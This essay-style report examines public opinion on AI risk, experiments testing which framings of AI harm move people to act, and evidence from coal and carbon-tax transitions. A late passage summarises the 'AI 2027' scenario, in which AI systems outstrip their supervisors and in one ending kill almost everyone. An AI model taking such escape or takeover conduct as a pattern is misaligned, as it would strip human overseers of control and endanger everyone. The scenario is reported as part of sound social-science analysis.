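Data centres could have a similar effect. In October about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and opposition was higher still when the site was in their own community. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society. People who have spent a year fighting a noisy data centre near their home may well think AI is bad for society without having heard of Jacob Coxon.

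British opinion suggests that the cause is not specific to American politics. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults from 12 to 15 June 2026, also before the summer's incidents, and Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI* that attitudes had become more negative over the previous three years.

The best evidence would come from a survey already under way when important news broke. Suppose a pollster was interviewing 300 randomly chosen people a day in the week Coxon resigned. Job losses and electricity bills would hardly have changed overnight, so a sudden change in answers after the resignation would probably be due to the news. But the survey would measure only the immediate reaction, which might fade within weeks.

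Repeating the same questions over a longer period would show whether a change in opinion lasted. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports answers from about 1,300 Americans to the same core questions in February–March and again in June–July 2026, though both rounds came before September. The British government has also started a yearly survey, for which its science and technology department, DSIT (2026), collected 30,698 usable responses between November 2025 and March 2026. The next round will let researchers compare responses from before and after summer 2026.

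The most useful evidence would come from repeating survey questions about separate risks over time. If warnings about extinction changed public opinion, fear of extinction should rise more than fear of unemployment. Most of the repeated questions are about AI in general, so their results combine the two fears.

### Worried people with other priorities

Concern about AI has not made it a leading issue for many voters. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction and did not put AI in their top two. So the share who did both was about:

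27% − 25% = 2%

That is roughly one in 13 of the people who thought extinction likely. Among the remaining voters, about 4 in 73 named AI, or one in 18. These figures are rough because of rounding, but people who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

The "don't care" in Jain's title goes too far, since a low ranking may only mean that other problems seem more pressing. Some respondents may also have said extinction was likely without having thought about it much before the poll. The poll came before the summer's events, so the ranking may have changed since. Exit polls from the November midterms provide a later measure.

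Some people worry about AI but see nothing they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." This sounds more like the fear that van Stekelenburg and Klandermans link to staying at home than like anger.

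Voters who want to act on AI risk have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and the share was similar in both parties.

The parties differ more on how alarmed they are, and which party is more worried has changed since 2023. In the May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump saw a threat to humanity, against 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The polls worded their questions differently, which can easily raise or lower both parties' figures but is less likely to change which party is more worried. Trump has called the warnings a hoax and opposes a slowdown,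 and some of his supporters have probably followed him.

Opinion on AI risk is still far from fully divided along political lines. In Politico's poll, 17% of Trump's 2024 voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the same share as among voters on the left. More of Trump's voters wanted to pause AI development (44%) than to continue it (40%).

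## Which framings of AI risk move people in experiments?

An experiment can show whether a warning about AI makes people more worried, because the researcher decides at random who reads it. Large random groups contain about the same mix of ages, party loyalties and people afraid for their jobs, so if their answers differ afterwards, what they read is the likely reason. A poll can show that people became more worried after a warning, but not that the warning was the cause. Academics and campaigners have both tested messages about AI, though some of the campaigners' tests have no comparison group. Saying yes to a researcher is also much easier than going to a meeting, so people whose answers change may not act differently.

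### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru and other critics argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its current harms, such as biased decisions, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi recorded their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any answers (preregistration), which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a result that suits the researcher.

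Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but, contrary to the hypothesis, no less concerned about immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that argues for other ways of talking about AI, also accepts this finding. People were also much more worried about immediate harms to begin with.

A finding of no distraction is only as good as the experiment's ability to detect one. Suppose the 10,800 people had fallen evenly into three groups of 3,600. On the d scale from the climate experiments, the 95% margin of error would be:

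1.96 × √(2 ÷ 3,600) = 0.05

A single experiment with three groups of 1,200 people would have a margin of error of 0.08. These experiments are very unlikely to have missed a large distraction effect, but they might have missed a very small one, and small effects could add up over years of news.

The result is about worry, and a reader can give both extinction and biased software the highest rating. Front-page space, foundation budgets and the relative weight voters give each issue have fixed totals, so more for one issue means less for others. An editor who puts extinction on the front page can't use that space for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested because of a false match. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against the claim that readers stop caring about people like Williams after reading about extinction. Testing Gebru's complaint about money would take other evidence, such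 as a study of grants.

### Eighteen messages in order of preference

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people online. They had written 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

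Their method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Suppose one question showed a message about jobs, one about children, one about weapons and one about extinction, and a respondent chose jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two clicks settle five of the six possible comparisons:

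- jobs beats children, weapons and extinction
- children and weapons both beat extinction

Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown, and other questions will probably settle it. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the times people chose it as worst from the times they chose it as best, and divide by the times it appeared. If a message appeared 100 times and people picked it as best 40 times and worst 15 times, the score is:

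(40 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.25

A message that people picked as best and worst equally often would score 0.

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, which helps because many call everything very important when they rate messages one at a time. It also produces a lot of data from a modest sample. With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

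But the score doesn't measure whether anyone would act. A person who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages and a person who would never sign one could both find the jobs message the most compelling and the extinction message the least, and their answers would be identical. A sample of 1,063 people of either kind would therefore produce the same ranking. Everyone in the study received a message, so there was also no control group to show how many people would have acted anyway.

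Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality. Trump voters were among the groups most receptive to messages about weapons.

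Existential risk ranked fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, and worst or second worst in most other groups. The paper's summary slightly overstates this when it calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". These rankings are still poor for anyone hoping to build a mass movement on extinction, though young adults, who join protests more readily than pensioners, may be a partial exception.

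With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can also change a theme's average score considerably. Mental health scored badly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. A better sentence might have raised the score for existential risk as well. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length, tried several styles within each theme, and found that theme mattered more than style. They also say that they tried very few of the vast number of possible messages.

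Their focus groups also cast doubt on the top-ranked message. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect themselves. A message that people rate as the most compelling can therefore lead them to retrain rather than protest.

### Eleven arguments and a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a preregistered trial in March 2026, it tested arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 British adults. Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, which carries the lab's own summary, says there were 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental damage was most strongly linked to willingness to act, job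 losses much less so, and extinction least of all.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores from an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The lab probably set the strongest argument at 100 and measured the others against it, since the top score is exactly 100. The scores can't be percentages of people willing to act, because no argument persuades everybody. Zero may stand for a group that read no argument. It can't stand for the weakest argument, because extinction came last and still scored 14.

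If so, the index shows the order and the relative gaps but hides how large any effect was. Suppose people who read nothing rated their willingness to act at 4.00 out of 7, readers of the environmental argument at 4.50 and readers of the extinction argument at 4.07. Extinction would then score:

(4.07 − 4.00) ÷ (4.50 − 4.00) = 0.14, or 14 out of 100

If the three averages were instead 4.00, 4.05 and 4.007, extinction would again score 14, but even the best argument would have moved people by only 0.05 points. A campaigner deciding whether to rewrite all her leaflets would want to know which of these cases was closer to the truth.

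The trial also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and over a quarter had signed by the end. Signing is a better measure than a stated intention, but it is still easy to do. In the European surveys that Klandermans describes, about the same share of people had signed some petition in the past year, and the trial's participants had just spent part of their day thinking about AI.

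Just over a quarter of the whole sample signed the petition, but we would have to compare the groups to find out which argument produced signatures. That total could mean that 32% of the people who read about the environment signed and 24% of those who read about extinction did, which would confirm the index. It could also mean that the figures were 27% and 26%, in which case the environmental argument would have made people say they were more willing to act without getting many more of them to sign.

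The groups were also fairly small for this purpose. If the lab divided its participants evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one. With a quarter of them signing, the 95% margin for the difference between two groups is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 315) = 0.07, or 7 points

A real difference of 3 or 4 points, which would matter a great deal to a national campaign, could easily go unnoticed.

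*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people came to the London protest that PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction, held in February 2026, its largest so far. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. These figures reflect different kinds of effort, since signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. The Pennsylvania petitioners also had a specific building to stop. As Truthout points out, each data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, so there is an official who can refuse. People who fear extinction have no equivalent official to appeal to, and this may explain the difference in turnout as much as the subject does.

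Willingness to act can also mean changing one's own habits. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, has run an online experiment on AI's energy use and energy conservation. Someone who saves energy because AI uses so much of it is responding privately and may never ask politicians to act.

### Why jobs led one ranking and not the other

The two studies seem to disagree about jobs, but they asked different people to do different things.

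| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | United States | Britain |
| Date | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Material | 18 short messages on six themes | 11 arguments |
| Environmental harm included | No | Yes |
| Task | Pick the best and worst of four | Read, report willingness to act, sign or refuse a petition |
| Jobs | First | 58 out of 100 |
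| Extinction | Last | Last, 14 out of 100 |

The most important difference is probably that the American survey had no message about water, electricity or land, the theme that came first in the British trial. If it had included one, jobs might have come second. Jobs might also have done worse in Britain regardless of the other messages, because British participants had to say whether they would take action. The American focus groups had already suggested that people often keep fears about their jobs private.

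Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and living costs made messages about jobs stronger in the United States that autumn. They also note that European workers tend to be more relaxed about AI and have better legal protection. British workers have a legal right to notice and, after two years, to redundancy pay, while most Americans can lose a job without either. It is a guess whether this explains any of the gap. Researchers would need to run the same experiment in both countries in the same week to find out.

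News also affects the results. During Social Change Lab's study, X's chatbot Grok was in the news because people were using it to make fake nude pictures. In the week when coverage peaked, anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers. A study in a different month could rank the middle framings differently, though extinction came last in both countries, five months apart.

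Relationships are another case where the label matters. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%), yet relationships scored only 38 in the British trial. Children did much better in the American test. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that the relationships score would rise if the argument were about children who befriend chatbots. The survey gives this some support, since 69% of parents worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI. The prediction is reasonable, but it combines evidence from a British trial, an American ranking and an opinion poll, and no one has yet tested it.

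### Were people avoiding the thought of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages do badly: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with information that relates to their own lives. All three come from earlier research on other subjects. The survey did not measure any of them, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying them to AI is an inference. We can still check each explanation against the survey's ranking by asking what order of messages that explanation would predict.

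The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits the low score for extinction but not the rest of the order. Weapons of mass destruction also kill large numbers of people, and messages about them did better than those about inequality. People in the focus groups also brought up deaths when explaining their concern for children, mentioning the suicides of Adam Raine and of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida. The underlying theory has problems too. In Many Labs 4, several laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which thinking about death is supposed to make people defend their country against criticism, and found no clear effect.

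The second explanation concerns arithmetic. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every four months. Someone who extends the first four months' gain in a straight line will expect it to reach 7 times its starting level after two years, while six doublings give:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64

People do make this mistake, and it would make a story of runaway AI seem absurd. But it should also make rapid job losses seem absurd, since they depend on the same progress, yet the job-loss framing came first. A researcher could test the explanation by showing half the participants a simple chart of the growth before they read about extinction. If the chart made no difference, that would count against the explanation.

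Personal relevance is a better explanation, since most people have had a job and everyone has been a child. Yet people without children ranked the messages about children second, and Social Change Lab found that concern for others, especially those whom people feel responsible for, was associated with action. So "relevant to me" would have to include what is relevant to other people's families. *The Day After* is also a problem for the paper's argument, because it frightened millions of Americans about a nuclear war that had never happened. The paper's answer is that viewers in 1983 knew pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That may be true, but if a war 38 years earlier counts as personal experience, the explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome.

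*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* puts the third reason differently, arguing that stories that move people need a victim to rescue and a part for the listener to play, and that extinction offers neither. The paper doesn't say this, but the idea is close to Benford and Snow's account of framing and fits the results at least as well. Stories about a drained reservoir or a lonely teenager give the listener someone to protect and usually a company to blame. A test would keep the extinction risk and add the missing parts, such as named companies, a licensing law and a date for the vote. If that version did well, the problem would be how people usually talk about extinction. If it still came last, campaigners would have a much stronger reason to drop the subject.

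### Anger

In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was more strongly associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety were. This agrees with the research on protest that van Stekelenburg and Klandermans review. However, the lab could randomly assign arguments but not emotions, so the link may not be causal. People who already distrust technology companies may get angrier in response to any argument about AI and also be more willing to sign a petition. If so, making other people angry might not make them more willing to act.

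Timing is a second possible cause. In the trial, people were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now than on later ones. A data centre that is drying up a river this summer is both present and infuriating, while extinction in 2035 is neither, so it is hard to know whether timing or anger explains the difference.

*Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, 2025) found that outrage predicted how widely petitions spread online but not how many signatures they got. Gloomy climate messages also increased sharing but not effort. The two findings on anger can both be right, because a reader angry about her water supply is in a different position from one who sees a stranger's furious post. But a campaign that judges its messages by how often people share them will probably choose the wrong ones.

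### The researchers' other jobs

Many of the people who study this question also want to build a movement. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI's risks. Their co-author Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, which runs campaigns for political and charitable clients, and Rowan Emslie works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had argued from psychology and polls that extinction was the wrong subject, and they present the message test as confirmation.

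Social Change Lab, whose founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and whose recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund, found that environmental arguments work best. Its staff include researchers with doctorates and publications in scientific journals. Its director mentions having been head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam in *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding request on Manifund, a website that matches projects with donors.

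The finding still deserves weight, because people who run campaigns lose time and money if they fool themselves about what works, and a preregistered randomised trial leaves much less room for wishful thinking than a focus group. The remaining risk is that some messages are better written than others. Someone who has spent years describing environmental damage may write a better paragraph about rivers than about superintelligence. One safeguard would be to have people who believe in each argument write the best version of it, so that PauseAI writes the message about extinction and a trade union writes the one about jobs.

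In its request for $52,750, the lab acknowledged the main weakness of its plan, that messages which work in an experiment may fail to mobilise anyone outside it. The trial it eventually ran was considerably larger than the original design, which had eight groups and about 1,600 participants.

Hoes and Gilardi work at universities and don't run a campaign, so their study is the most detached of the three. It is also the furthest from mobilisation, because its main results are about people's worries.

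### Whose warning do people believe?

In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the research firm Engagious told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this message fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

This result is surprising in one way, since Musk is better liked on the right than on the left. But the message named all three men together, so we can't tell which of them put conservatives off. They are also an odd choice of expert, because a listener might reasonably think that a man who warns of disaster while selling the product is either exaggerating its power or untrustworthy. People could respond quite differently to an independent tester, a doctor or a retired general, and the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to scientists who have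 nothing to sell.

To separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the warning, a researcher could give everyone the same text and change only the named source. One group might read that METR had found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before, another would read the same finding attributed to Anthropic, and a third would read it without a source. Half of each group could also be asked to do something specific, such as urge Congress to demand the evidence. That would show whether people respond to the evaluation, to the evaluator's independence, or only to having something to do. Modest effects seem likely, since the consensus message did so little for climate policy.

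In the same round of Engagious's research, respondents supported all six policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures Engagious was testing include a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, and more say for citizens over data centres. If this result holds up, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction before asking them to support precautions. They would still have to make people care enough to vote on the issue, and support in a survey does not show that people care that much.

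In Britain, Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults and tested five policy messages in real time. Tests like these usually record how people react while they watch or listen, so they are better at identifying phrases that put people off than at predicting what people will do later. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Her complaint sets "us" against "those people" and doesn't mention danger.

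### Choosing an audience

A ranking for the whole country can hide a small group that is much readier to act, and a few per cent of the population is enough for a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for such groups in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, in which respondents had placed themselves between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs. They first merged questions that people tended to answer alike, so that five similar questions about the economy would not count five times, and then used a computer program to sort people into groups with similar answers.

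More groups always fit the data better, so the researchers needed a rule for when to stop. They used one that adds a penalty for complexity, and chose the number of groups with a low value of:

k × log n − 2 × log L

Here n is the number of respondents, k is the number of quantities the program estimates, and L measures how well the groups fit the data. With 10,000 respondents, log n is about 9.2, so each extra quantity has to raise log L by at least 4.6 to be worth including. They used this rule to settle on 20 groups and identified five as both worried about AI and inclined to civic action.

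They recommend two of these in particular. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, use AI eagerly and go to protests much more often than average. They are also twice as likely as others to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are older, better off and fairly progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about their own work.

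This is a sensible way to find people who might join a campaign. But the researchers chose the groups partly because their members already take part in politics, so the approach can't show that any message would make them more active. The advice to avoid large abstract dangers also suits the World Guardians poorly, since 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in war, and they see AI's existential risks as adding to the other threats they fear. A campaign that recruits mainly progressives could also hasten polarisation on AI. Messages about children carry less of that risk, because both parties' voters care about children.

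### From chatbots to catastrophes

For people who mainly fear extinction, the advice to talk about jobs and children makes sense only if the resulting public pressure also helps reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues describe how anger over a teenager's suicide might lead politicians to demand testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. An agency with the staff and powers to test a chatbot for its effect on children could also test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

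The paper acknowledges that this approach has a weakness, because politicians can satisfy angry parents with much smaller measures. An age limit on chatbots would address the parents' complaint but do nothing about biological weapons. Companies might even prefer an age limit, since they would lose some young customers but face no new limits on their most advanced research. The paper therefore advises campaigners to tie each visible harm to a demand for wider oversight from the start. It also warns that industry may respond by dismissing the campaign as a moral panic.

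Part of this could be tested by showing one group a story about a child harmed by a chatbot, showing a second group the same story with a paragraph linking it to the lack of independent testing, and then asking both whether the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. If only the second group became more supportive, the campaign would need to include the link. If neither did, campaigners would be building a movement for child safety, which is worthwhile but not their original aim. Hoes and Gilardi found that hearing about extinction did not make people care less about present harms, so a campaign can probably mention both.

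## Do stories about a managed transition win support?

Someone who expects AI to take her job will probably want to know how she will live afterwards. A transition narrative tries to answer such questions by describing how society gets from the present to a changed future, who gains, who loses and who decides. Transition narratives about AI are too new for anyone to know whether they will win support. But governments have been closing coal mines and taxing fuel for decades, and researchers have measured how voters responded.

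### A fund for workers and a tax on drivers

Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the American union for oil, chemical and atomic workers, had campaigned for the 1970 law on workplace safety. He knew that the stricter rules he wanted on toxic chemicals might close some of his own members' plants. In the early 1990s he proposed a "Superfund for workers". The United States already had a Superfund to clean up poisoned land, and he thought workers deserved at least as much. People who lost their jobs because of environmental rules would receive an income and college fees while they prepared for other work. He modelled the proposal on the 1944 law for returning soldiers, which the American Legion had drafted.

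Environmentalists disliked the word "Superfund", and by 1995 Mazzocchi's colleagues were calling the plan a just transition. The term now means policy that compensates the workers and places harmed by a change, and retrains the workers.

France showed what can happen without a managed transition. In November 2018 about 280,000 people, many in the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry, blocked roads and roundabouts. The government planned to raise fuel taxes in January, by 6.5 cents a litre on diesel and 2.9 cents on petrol, partly to reduce carbon emissions. Diesel already cost about a fifth more than a year earlier, mainly because of the oil price. Fuel taxes take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, and people in small towns often have no other way to get to work. Most of the revenue would have gone into the general budget. President Macron had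 also recently limited the wealth tax to property, so protesters could say that he was cutting taxes for the rich while making drivers pay for climate policy.

The government cancelled the increase within three weeks, and Macron then promised about €10 billion in income top-ups and tax cuts. The plan failed largely because its costs fell first on people with little money and no alternative. But the yellow vests also demanded the right for citizens to call referendums, so more money might not have satisfied all of them.

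### Bundling climate policy with jobs and housing

After cap and trade failed in the US Senate, some campaigners stopped looking for a deal with Republicans and proposed a Green New Deal, which combined climate measures with jobs, housing and health care. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested whether such a bundle is more popular than climate policy alone.

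In June and July 2019 they showed 2,476 Americans pairs of randomly assembled policy packages and asked which of the two they preferred. This is called a conjoint experiment. In the first of two, the packages varied in their economic programme, social programme, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and political sponsors. Each person judged three pairs:

2,476 × 3 × 2 = 14,856 packages

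Because each package's contents were chosen at random, the researchers could calculate how much each element raised or lowered the share of contests a package won.

| Element | Compared with | Change in share of contests won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job guarantee | No economic programme | +12 points |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | No economic programme | +10 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | No economic programme | +6 |
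| Affordable housing | No social programme | +11 |
| $15 minimum wage | No social programme | +9 |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month | Up $10 a month | −12 |
| Household energy costs up $55 a month | Up $10 a month | −21 |

The job guarantee raised support twice as much as retraining did. Its effect was about the same size as that of a $25 difference in a household's monthly energy bill, so a popular promise can offset a cost, but not a very large one. Health insurance and free college tuition made the package more popular with Democrats and less popular with Republicans. Bergquist and colleagues found no strong evidence that the economic programmes reduced Republican support.

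It would be a mistake to interpret 12 points as 12% more Americans supporting a climate law. One package in every pair had to win, so the average package won 50% of its contests. If the four economic options (including none) appeared equally often, a package with no economic programme won about:

50 − (0 + 12 + 10 + 6) ÷ 4 = 43%

A package with a job guarantee was chosen about 55% of the time. Participants had to choose one of two packages even if they disliked both, and they didn't have to consider whether Congress would ever fund the job guarantee.

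Including a carbon tax raised support by 4 to 6 points, but how the government would distribute the revenue made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the French story, because if people were mainly worried about distribution, a plan that returned the money to them should have won more support. Perhaps they paid more attention to the stated rise in their energy bill, or did not expect to receive the money.

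### Spain closes its coal mines

Spain provides evidence from a real election. In October 2018, six months before a national election, its Socialist government agreed with unions and companies to close most of the country's remaining coal mines by the end of the year. The government promised about €250 million over a decade, with early retirement for older miners, retraining for younger ones, and work restoring the land around the pits.

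Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared how the Socialist vote changed in coal-mining municipalities and elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the party rose from 20% to 26% in other towns and from 30% to 37.8% in mining towns:

(37.8 − 30) − (26 − 20) = 1.8 points

The real difference was also 1.8 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for the Socialists having always been stronger in mining towns and for their gains nationwide. It assumes that without the agreement their vote would have risen by the same amount in both kinds of town.

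A gain of 1.8 points is small, but most politicians would expect to lose votes in a town after closing its mine. Further tests and interviews in *Political costs of phasing out coal may be fewer than expected* suggest that the gain came from the unions' support for the agreement. Miners did not have to judge the government's promise on their own, because people they trusted had negotiated it and could complain if the money did not arrive.

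Spain was an easy case in some ways. The mines were losing money, and European rules meant that most would have had to close or repay their subsidies anyway, so miners were choosing between closure with help and closure without it. Real Instituto Elcano's *From phasing-out to phasing-in* reports that coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2025) credits Spain's transition policies with more than €1 billion in investment and over 5,000 jobs in clean industries, though those jobs didn't necessarily go to former miners.

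Money alone may not be enough to win support. Germany promised its coal regions up to €40 billion, but the AfD, a far-right party that opposes the coal exit, still became the strongest party in much of Lusatia, one of the largest of those regions. The payments plainly did not win much loyalty, though this doesn't prove that they failed, because the AfD is strong across eastern Germany for many reasons.

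### Why people doubt they will be paid

In early 2019 the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked about 3,000 people in France about a carbon tax that would return its revenue equally, €110 a year to each adult. They calculated that about 70% of people would gain financially, but only 14% of respondents expected to, and about 70% opposed the plan. Telling people that they would probably gain changed few minds, and opponents of the tax were especially likely to reject this information.

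Drivers see a carbon tax every time they fill the tank, while the rebate arrives later and may go unnoticed. Canada sent households carbon rebates, and its budget watchdog calculated that most received more than they paid in the tax. Many Canadians still thought they were losing money, and in 2025 the government stopped charging the tax to consumers.

The record of past promises matters too. In 1962 the United States set up a programme to help workers who lost their jobs to imports, and union leaders came to call it "burial insurance". Congress let it lapse in 2022. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti cites the programme's poor record as a reason to doubt that retraining could cope with mass job losses from AI.

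General distrust of politicians may matter less than expected. *Political trust and climate policy choice*, a conjoint experiment in Germany, found that people with low and high political trust did not differ in how they responded to the features of climate policies. But participants in such experiments compare policy packages as described, so they can prefer a package with compensation and still doubt that any government would deliver it.

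I think the best reason for doubt is timing. While the mine is open, miners can strike, and the government needs their agreement. After it closes, they have only a promise, which a later government can easily break. The problem would be worse in a society where AI did nearly all the work, because nobody could put pressure on the people in charge by refusing to work. Piven and Cloward thought poor people depend on the power to disrupt, and a permanently unemployed population would have lost most of it.

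### Five stories about AI

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed three manifestos about AI. They asked what future each one describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much control people have over what happens. The manifestos came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name; the investor Marc Andreessen; and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute.

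In Andreessen's story, intelligence and energy become so cheap that almost everyone prospers. Entrepreneurs are the heroes, regulators and sceptics are obstacles, and people take care of strangers through markets. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. DAIR wants communities that AI has harmed to decide which systems anyone should build, and to be free to refuse them.

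Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories make AI's course seem predetermined and so narrow the choices that governments consider. Their argument is convincing for Andreessen but less so for MIRI and DAIR. MIRI calls for an international "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could change the outcome, and DAIR treats AI as something people can reshape or reject. The study also uses only one text per group, none of them from a trade union or a legislator.

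With two more stories that became influential after 2025, and a split between people who want to slow AI and people who mainly describe disaster, the main positions look roughly like this:

| Story | Promised future | Who pays | Who decides | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance | Growth makes most things cheap | Workers who lose their jobs, at least at first | Entrepreneurs and investors | Few rules, sometimes a basic income |
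| Paced or paused transition | Similar benefits, later and more safely | AI companies, and people who wait longer for the benefits | Governments, perhaps by treaty | Licences, independent testing, limits on training |
| Loss of control | Extinction, or survival after a late slowdown | Everyone | A few company heads and officials, then perhaps AI systems | Openness about progress, and a slowdown |
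| Normal technology | Gradual change over decades | Workers in shrinking occupations | Employers, courts and existing regulators | Ordinary regulation, stronger defences, training |
| Concentrated power | The public shares the ownership | Shareholders and AI companies | Elected governments | Public stakes, taxes on AI |

The best-known loss-of-control story is "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional company automates its own research, and within months its systems are far more capable than the people supervising them. In one ending the company races against China, and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other the company slows down and keeps control, and most people become rich without working, but a small committee of company heads and officials holds nearly all the power. The public appears mainly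 in the background. In late 2026, for example, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington, but they play no further part in the plot.

Also in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that a new ability spreads through the economy slowly because companies have to reorganise their work, check that the technology is reliable and satisfy regulators. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors. If this is right, unions, courts and schools have time to respond, and much of the remaining work will be supervising AI. This slow pace is reassuring, but a translator can still lose her living in one year even if the whole economy takes 30 years to adjust.

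People who tell the same story can disagree about money. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional. Andreessen's manifesto rejects a basic income because he thinks it would turn people into farmed animals. Neither explains how a citizen could make sure she received her share. Under the ownership story, she would at least have a legal claim. That makes it the most direct answer to the problem of timing, provided a later government could not sell the shares.

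### The policies on offer

In Semafor's *AI exacerbates ‘class divide,’ progressive poll shows*, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal American group, dismisses basic income as an answer to AI. He prefers Senator Bernie Sanders's idea of a public stake in AI companies. Public ownership isn't only a left-wing policy, since the Trump administration took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The amount of money per person might disappoint people, though. Suppose AI companies were worth $4 trillion, the public owned 20% of them, and the shares paid out 3% a year to 260 million adults:

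$4,000 billion × 0.20 × 0.03 = $24 billion

$24 billion ÷ 260 million = about $92 each

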